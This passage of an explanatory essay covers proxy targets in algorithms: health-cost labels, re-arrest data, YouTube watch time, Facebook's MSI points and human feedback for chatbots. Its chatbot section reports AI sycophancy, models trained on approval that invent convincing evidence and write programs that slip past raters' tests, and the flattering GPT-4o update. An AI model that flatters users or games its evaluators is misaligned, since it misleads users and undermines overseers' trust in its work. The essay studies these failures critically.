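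They also consider this mechanism harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. Testing a face recognition system's accuracy in each group will show whether it makes more mistakes with Black people, but the cost algorithm did well on the same test. Health data pose a particular risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) note in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that these data contain errors in both the inputs and the outcomes, so a model can repeat existing medical mistakes and even magnify them.

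*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual tests miss the problem. Developers first choose something in the data to represent the outcome of interest (measurement), then train a model to predict that proxy (prediction). The cases held back for testing have the same faulty label, as with the hiring models, so they test only the prediction step. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a similar analysis, which attributes the problem to the habit of defining accuracy as a match between predictions and labels.

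Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment, devised by other researchers, in which one imagines a model that predicts its label perfectly and asks what would still be worrying about using it. A model that predicted cost perfectly would still rank under-treated patients too low.

### Re-arrest as a label for reoffending

American judges often decide whether to release someone awaiting trial. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that over 60 per cent of the US population lives in places where judges can consult a statistical risk score. The true target is usually whether the person would commit another crime, and the label is often whether police arrested the person again.

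Re-arrest has more problems than measurement error alone. Guerdan and colleagues identify five ways in which a label can differ from the outcome of interest. If a decision cannot affect the outcome, as when software estimates the nutritional content of food, only measurement error applies. If it can, all five may:

| Source of mismatch | How it can arise in decisions about release |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police do not find out about every offence, and they watch some areas more closely than others. |
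| Intervention effects | Supervision stops someone from reoffending, so the record makes that person look low-risk without it. |
| Selective labels | Nobody can observe what people in jail would have done if a judge had released them. |
| Selection bias | Judges released some groups less often, so the data say less about those groups. |
| Confounding | A judge reacted to something in court that also affects reoffending but is missing from the data. |

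Several of these can also affect the health programme. For example, if extra care keeps a patient well, her later records will understate how much she needed it. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this and ruled out a large effect of the programme on their health measures.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that giving a model more information can make it worse when the label is biased. Suppose Dan and Eve were each arrested twice last year. Police make an arrest for one offence in five in Dan's neighbourhood, so he probably committed about 10 offences. They make an arrest for one in twenty in Eve's, so she probably committed about 40. Suppose also that people tend to move halfway back toward an average of 20 offences a year. Next year Dan will commit about 15 offences and Eve about 30, but Dan can expect three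 arrests and Eve only 1.5. A model given their neighbourhoods as well as their arrest records will correctly predict more arrests for Dan, but wrongly rate him as the greater risk to the public. With the arrest records alone, it will rate them equally, which is closer to the truth.

Leaving out an input Z improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, Z is positively related to the label but negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for models whose predictions are linear in Z. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random error, the usual advice to include more information generally holds.

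A developer can calculate how Z relates to the label, but needs the true outcome to calculate the rest. For crime, that outcome may be impossible to observe. Using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested whether to add the level of policing in the area to a model that used age and past arrests. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, they simulated it under different assumptions. The model did better without the policing level if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, and better with it if they were sufficiently more likely to. Nobody can tell from the arrest data which is true. Researchers can sometimes measure a particular offence more directly. For example, one team used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much people speed in different neighbourhoods.

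Health need is easier to check. Using the hospital data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost and compared each model's choices with the illnesses that patients later had. One model used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses, and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. The data were synthetic because the real records were confidential, but Obermeyer and colleagues had generated them to resemble the originals. A hospital could also pay for thorough examinations of a random sample of patients, including those who rarely see a doctor. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that even a sample too small for training can help a developer decide which inputs to use.

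## Watch time and clicks as a measure of what users value

Health spending was a misleading measure for hospitals, but their software did little to change what patients spent. Software that picks videos and posts changes what people watch and, before long, what publishers make for them. YouTube and Facebook both say they want to give people something they value, though they also sell advertising and earn more when people stay longer. Neither company can measure value directly, so their engineers have optimized for a series of stand-ins, starting with clicks.

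### From clicks to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the software was designed to maximize views. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, he describes a user looking for footage of a recent fight. YouTube might suggest a clip with a punch in its thumbnail, but the video only showed a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would then try another clip, and perhaps another.

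Someone who opened four misleading clips before finding the fight added five views to the total, four more than someone who found it at once, so the software's failures inflated the count. Some creators depended on these extra views. After the rules changed, one complained to Goodrow that he had quit his job to make misleading videos and would have to go back to work.

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that the time people spent watching would become the main signal for recommending videos. It likened the old system to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. Daily views fell by about 20 per cent when the change took effect on 15 March. Goodrow was alarmed until he saw that as many people were visiting the site as before and that watch time was rising. The steady number of visits was better evidence of whether viewers were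 better off, because a system designed to increase watch time will probably increase it either way.

YouTube soon treated watch time as evidence of value in its own right. Later in 2012, it told creators that more watching was a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and that it also created more chances to earn money. When YouTube extended the change to search results, it called the experiment positive because it had produced "less clicking, more watching".

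### A billion hours a day

In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose that "all other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time". *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes the email, which it takes from a book on company goals by the investor John Doerr. A year later the chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a target of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. This was ten times the existing level and about a fifth of the time people spent watching television, according to Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*.

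The email's opening words had allowed for other considerations. According to a Shortform summary of this episode, the team sometimes made decisions that reduced watch time in the short term, but it always calculated the loss. As the deadline approached, it made about 150 small changes that each increased watch time by around 0.2 per cent, which compounds to about 35 per cent. YouTube reached a billion hours in October 2016.

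An effect of 0.2 per cent is too small for users to notice. Only a large experiment can detect it, and only in something the company records for nearly everyone. A change that made viewers slightly more glad that they had watched would not have shown up unless it also changed how long they watched.

YouTube's *You know what's cool?* (2017), which announced the milestone, still described watch time as a better guide than views to whether someone "really enjoyed" a video. Goodrow was more doubtful in a 2021 post for YouTube, writing that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and that YouTube did not want people to regret what they watched.

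YouTube's remedy was *valued watch time*. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. Since most people never answer, it trains a model to predict how everyone else would have rated the video. It withholds some answers from training to check the predictions. As with the hospitals' cost predictions, this tests how well the model predicts the label, but not how well the label measures the true target.

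Goodrow concedes that even an accurate satisfaction score can be the wrong target. Someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. For news and information, YouTube therefore lets trained evaluators' assessments override clicks, watch time and surveys. It is unclear how far surveys replaced watch time. When Fortune (2019) asked about new quality metrics, YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

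### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing the goal he gave product teams from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people have more meaningful social interactions (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained that the News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open Facebook, would favour posts that friends might discuss with each other. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

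Facebook had another motive, according to internal documents that former product manager Frances Haugen gave to Congress and the press. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually stop using Facebook.

Data scientists had little more than a month to turn "meaningful" into a number. The result, called *meaningful social interactions* or MSI, gave each post points for what people did with it. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the main weights for the first half of 2018:

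| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, including "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook treated a comment of about five different words as long enough to be significant. It then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A six-word comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points whether it was an insult or a message of sympathy, as much as nine likes from friends if those counted in full.

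The weights had some research behind them. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting than about the type of interaction. Facebook counted a reshare without added text as five likes, even though many respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw this as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

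One reason may be that Facebook based the weights only partly on the surveys. It also ran experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. Feedback that keeps people posting is useful to a company worried about declining activity, but it isn't necessarily feedback that people find meaningful. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society also pointed out that the document describing the surveys didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had done a significant amount of research and tested several versions before the launch.

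### Rewarding arguments

The change worked by Facebook's usual measures. Internal tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz describes a later internal note that also credits it with raising revenue and time spent on the feed, although Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

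That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were spreading furthest. His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the algorithm, but Facebook's researchers found a similar pattern. In November 2018 one of them reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the same was true for many of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

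Political parties adapted too. Two Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its tone. Still, they fit what incentive theory predicts when a measure rewards effort spent on arguments as much as any other effort.

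Facebook's software and publishers both pushed the MSI score up. The software selected posts that would provoke comments, and publishers, seeing what it selected, wrote more of them. A test of MSI on posts from 2017 could have shown the first effect but not the second.

### When a fix lowers the score

Facebook's own staff proposed remedies, including reducing *downstream MSI*, a boost for posts that the software predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health information cut the spread of falsehoods, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

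Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. After meeting Zuckerberg in April, she wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Haugen later told a Senate subcommittee that staff bonuses were tied to the measure, as Good Morning America reported.

Within about two years, a score meant to represent meaningful interaction had become a condition that other improvements had to meet. Each step was ordinary management. Zuckerberg set a goal, data scientists defined it in points, and teams compared versions of the feed by the points they produced. Anyone who thought the points were wrong then had to propose a change that would look like a failure in the company's experiments.

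The cost of such a rule depends on how closely the score follows true value. Suppose a company tests many small changes, and that their effects on the score and on true value both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of r. If the company launches every change that raises the score, then

average effect of launched changes on true value = 0.8 × r

share of truly valuable changes rejected = arccos(r) / π

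The first figure is in standard deviations and the angle in the second is in radians. At r = 0.3, the average launched change improves true value by 0.24, compared with 0.80 if the company could see true value directly, and the company rejects 40 per cent of the changes that would have helped. r could fall once engineers have made the easy improvements that raise both the score and true value, such as demoting misleading thumbnails, because the remaining ways to raise the score may have little to do with value. If r falls below zero, the average launched change reduces true value.

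Facebook later changed the weights. It had already cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it told employees that the reaction would soon be worth nothing. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and comments of a single character. According to a planning document from that July, staff had consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

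Facebook publicly rejected the broader charge that it had caused polarisation or wanted it. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which research had traced back decades. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" of the company's motives. An internal Facebook memo also noted that polarisation had fallen in some countries where many people use social media. These are reasonable replies, but Haugen made neither claim when she told the UK Parliament that the company never set out to favour divisive content, which "just happened to be a side-effect". People inside the company made the narrower complaint that the score rewarded content Facebook's own researchers thought harmful.

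### Auditing Twitter from outside

Leaked documents are a selection, and they show what a company's staff believed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) instead tested Twitter's ranking system without the company's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which ranked largely by predicted engagement, had put at the top of the person's feed, and the latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about the tweets, including what emotions each tweet's author expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

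Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of the latest political tweets. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer them to the latest ones. Across all subjects, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Ranking by engagement therefore seems to have served users tolerably well overall but poorly on politics, which a single average would hide.

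Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what each user said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it also tended to remove tweets from the other political side, so a feed ranked this way might narrow what people read. The audit measured reactions to a small sample of tweets and did not change anyone's feed for long.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US election campaign. The researchers reordered the volunteers' feeds for ten days using a browser extension, which did not require X's cooperation. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others. Feelings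 toward the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer in people who saw fewer of these posts and colder in those who saw more. The change was small, but so was the intervention.

### What people do and what they say

Economists call the preferences that people's choices indicate *revealed preferences*, and the ones people report *stated preferences*. The companies have some good reasons to trust choices. Nearly everyone who uses a site leaves a record of their choices for every item they see, without any extra effort. Choosing also takes up some of a person's time, if only a few minutes, while anyone can tell a survey that they would like more documentaries without giving up anything. And people do seem to want ranked feeds. In a 2018 presentation that appears in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*,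 a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and noted that use drops immediately when Facebook turns it off. The same employee argued that ranking had made friendships on Facebook shallower, because there was no downside to adding a friend whose posts the software would hide.

Survey results can also be skewed by who chooses to answer. MediaPost quotes the observation that a star's loyal fans typically give "glowing survey responses", whatever others might think of the video. Suppose 50 of a video's 1,000 viewers are fans who would give it five stars, and the other 950 would give it two. The true average is 2.15. If half the fans answer the survey but only 2 per cent of the others do, the company gets 25 fives and 19 twos, for an average of 3.7. Surveying more viewers would not correct the error if the response rates stayed the same. Small samples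 are another problem. A YouTube representative told Social Media Today that the company didn't share survey results with creators because individual clips often had too few responses.

In practice, survey answers and behaviour are hard to keep apart as evidence. Facebook began using surveys in 2019 to find links that people considered worth their time (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*). It could survey only some people about some links, so it predicted the other answers partly from the engagement each post had received. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes surveys as a guide to how much weight each predicted action should get in the final score. Most of the information still comes from behaviour, and the surveys are used to interpret it. This is a sensible use of scarce survey data,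 provided the company keeps collecting fresh answers after the ranking has changed, because a comment may mean something different once publishers are trying to provoke comments.

Surveys can also reveal problems that don't show up in click data. Viewers have told YouTube in surveys that it shows them the same recommendations too often, according to PPC Land. When a viewer ignores a video seven times and opens it on the eighth, the click looks like a success.

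Behaviour over months may be a better guide than behaviour in the moment. Clegg told Verdict that Facebook's own research had found that hateful and polarising content discourages long-term use. YouTube similarly reports that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. If such results are general, a company could fix part of the problem by running its experiments for longer, without asking users anything. But people also return daily to things they wish they could give up, so even years of use don't prove that they value something.

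People's choices also depend on what the software has already shown them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved toward more conservative views on some issues. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to people continuing to follow accounts they had found while the algorithm was on, mainly those of conservative activists. An engineer who used the accounts people follow as a record of their preferences would partly be measuring the effect of the earlier ranking.

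## Human approval as a reward for chatbots

Chatbot developers ask people which of two answers is better, then train the chatbot to write more answers like the preferred one. This method, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, resembles a supervisor's rating. Software that ranks feeds, by contrast, learns mostly from what people click and watch. A person can weigh tact, clarity and relevance in a single judgment, and developers have no automatic check that covers all three. But people also like being agreed with, so their judgments can reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it flattered users.

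### From a comparison to a reward

Suppose the support company is building a chatbot. It starts with a model trained to predict text, then trains it to imitate good replies. A customer who dropped her phone asks the chatbot to confirm that the warranty covers the cracked screen, and it writes two replies. In one, it explains that the warranty excludes drops and offers to book a paid repair. In the other, it sympathises and agrees that she is covered. A *rater*, often a paid crowdworker, picks the one they think is better.

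The company uses thousands of such choices to train a reward model, as described in the first section, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

A company training a chatbot wants correct and useful replies, which experts could identify given enough time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the company settles for the opinions of hurried raters, and then for a reward model's predictions of those opinions, because only the predictions can be produced in the quantity that training requires.

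Comparing two replies solves the problem of leniency in supervisors' ratings, because a rater who is lenient toward everything is equally lenient toward both replies. A liking for long or friendly replies still affects her choice. She also can't tell which reply is right unless the company shows her the warranty, and she never learns whether the customer turned up at the shop expecting a free repair.

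It also matters whose opinion the company collects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful reply as if they had made the request themselves. On the public site Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' replies to their own questions. ChatGPT users can rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Real users know better than crowdworkers what they wanted, but the chatbot's flattery is directed at them and may sway their ratings.

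### Separating the reply from the rater

When two raters disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things from a reply. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychological testing that splits a label into parts belonging to the item and parts belonging to the person judging it:

| Part | How it might affect a rating of the warranty reply |
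|---|---|
| Shared view of the item | Most raters think the reply is good. |
| Difficulty of the item | The warranty is so badly worded that everyone struggles. |
| The rater's general tendency | One rater knows little about warranties and often gets such questions wrong. |
| The rater's own interpretation | One rater thinks kindness matters more here than brevity. |
| Passing circumstances | One rater is tired at the end of a shift. |

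Statisticians have worked on rater disagreement since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the right labels and each rater's reliability together. Chew and colleagues add the possibility that raters disagree because each has a different, defensible idea of the right label.

Chew and colleagues tried their approach on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the annotators reviewed all the labels, including their own, without knowing who had given them. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, ambiguity had the largest effect on the error rate. Their estimates imply an error rate of roughly 6 per cent on a clear pair and 35 per cent on an ambiguous one. When they counted only labels that the same annotator later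 rejected, the error rate varied greatly between annotators but almost not at all between sentence pairs. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about how to read the sentences, and collecting more labels would not have settled it. The numbers are rough because there were only four annotators and the measure of ambiguity came from the same labels.

A chatbot developer can use a model that separates the sources of disagreement only after recording who judged each reply, giving the same replies to several raters, and asking raters to repeat some judgments. If most of the disagreement comes from the replies, clearer instructions should help. If it comes from the raters, averaging their answers hides a real difference in what people want.

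The method can't remove a preference that all the raters share. If they all score flattering replies higher, the model treats flattery as part of a reply's quality. When consensus defines the right answer, a rater who disagrees with the others because only they checked the facts is marked wrong.

### A taste for agreement

Length is a simple example of contamination. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) reports that reward models' scores correlate strongly with answer length, and that training on those scores consistently makes answers longer. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that raters also approve flawed answers that are assertive or agree with the user. AI researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, such as flattering them or endorsing their mistakes.

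*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed evidence that raters encourage sycophancy. The researchers had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each of 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3 per cent of the time on new pairs, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

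Even a small preference can become a strong habit in training. If the developer uses the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and trains until nothing more can be gained, then

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((a − b) / λ)

where a and b are the reward scores of the two kinds of reply and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 56 per cent of the time. By the reward-model formula in the first section, this gives flattery a lead of 0.24. If λ is 0.1 and the starting model flatters in 10 per cent of its replies, the trained model will flatter in 55 per cent.

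Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It gave a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so the reward was not the only cause.

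Of course, a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Facebook's parent company, Meta, took this into account when they re-examined three sets of human comparisons. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The gaps below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less so:

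| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena's users | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Part of raters' preference for agreement is therefore relevance rather than contamination. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, the preference was much weaker when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. It was stronger on Chatbot Arena, perhaps because users there judged replies to their own questions, although the sources also differ in their questions and answers. Developers can apparently reduce this contamination by choosing whom to ask and how. Even so, a reward model trained mostly on users who were right may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues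 raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the data.

### Errors that raters miss

A rating is deficient if it leaves out whether the answer is correct, and raters often can't tell. Wen and colleagues studied this problem on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew how to program, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

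After training, the share of answers that the readers approved rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14 points. Neither the answers nor the programs were correct much more often. With one of the two reward models for reading, the readers accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41 per cent. The students accepted 48 per cent of wrong programs, up from 30 per cent. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests the students ran.

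In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the earlier paper's code. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The training program also cut the passages so short that in about 87 per cent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The model therefore had little to learn except how to sound persuasive. When they repeated one of the three experiments with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

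Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human readers or rerun the programming experiment, in which the training program had cut about a third of the problems short. They accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. But their result means that the original experiment mostly shows what happens when whoever gives the score can't check the answer, and is weak evidence of how often ordinary chatbot training misleads people. A crowdworker judging the warranty replies without seeing the warranty is in much the same position as those reward models.

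### Advice that people like

Raters also can't see how an answer will affect someone in the long run. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines advice about personal conflicts. The 11 chatbot models tested endorsed people's actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

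They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In half of the conditions, the chatbot was set up to be sycophantic. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. A separate experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, had similar results.

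In the first section's notation, sycophancy here raises C, the contamination in the rating, and lowers D, the benefit that the rating misses. Training on these people's ratings would therefore have made the advice worse. However, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after a conversation and don't know who later apologised. They also heard only the participants' side of their real conflicts, so some participants may have been right.

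### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a user's earlier conversations, and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

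Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, then

reward for flattery = 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

At w = 0.3 training discourages flattery slightly, and at w = 0.4 it encourages it.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release tracked sycophancy. It also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their clicks, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the model, but the test measured the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to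 win, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that users enjoyed. An employer has the same problem when it tests a hiring model on new ratings from the supervisors who supplied the old ones.

OpenAI's experienced testers chat with each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about a change in this model's tone and style, and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of these impressions. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

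The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise from ChatGPT. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

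OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several personalities. In its second account, three days later, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, weigh hands-on testing more heavily, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the A/B tests looked good. This last commitment deals most directly with what had gone wrong. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click, but it is still a form of approval, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to return to the chatbot that agreed with them.

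### Return visits as evidence of value

OpenAI's accounts mention usage only briefly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give usage a larger role. They report that by April the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI compared several candidate updates in the A/B test. Users of the winner, which staff called HH, preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day.

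OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy before the release.

The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI restored the version from late March, which was among the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died, but such cases can't establish how often the chatbot caused the crisis.

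An OpenAI spokeswoman defended return visits as a sign that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". They often are, but in research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation, and unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, high usage doesn't show that the heaviest users are benefiting.

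In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back on delusions. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people, and a linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who missed its manner, although OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day.

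### Sycophancy in later models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from several companies, from GPT-4o to early 2026 models such as Claude 4.6 Opus. They wrote 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify, and counted how often each model agreed when it should have questioned the claim. The rates ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, so a chatbot need not be highly sycophantic by this measure.

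Adding one paragraph about the user just before the message raised the rate of sycophancy in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, and this experiment supports that, though its users were invented.

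The test is also flawed because it contains no entirely true claims and counts only failures to object, so a chatbot that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. A developer who trained a chatbot using only this test could produce one that users rightly dislike, and would need people's opinions to find out.

### In defence of asking people

People's judgments also exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update. It had passed the automatic tests, but expert testers sensed a problem and ordinary users confirmed it within a weekend. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down clicks useful because they usually mean something went wrong. The reward model in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment was trained on people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Once it was given the passage, training on its scores made the answers much more accurate.

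Developers can also get better scores from the approval data they already have. Sharma and colleagues put an explicit request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored the replies. The highest-scoring replies were consistently less sycophantic than those that scored highest without the request.

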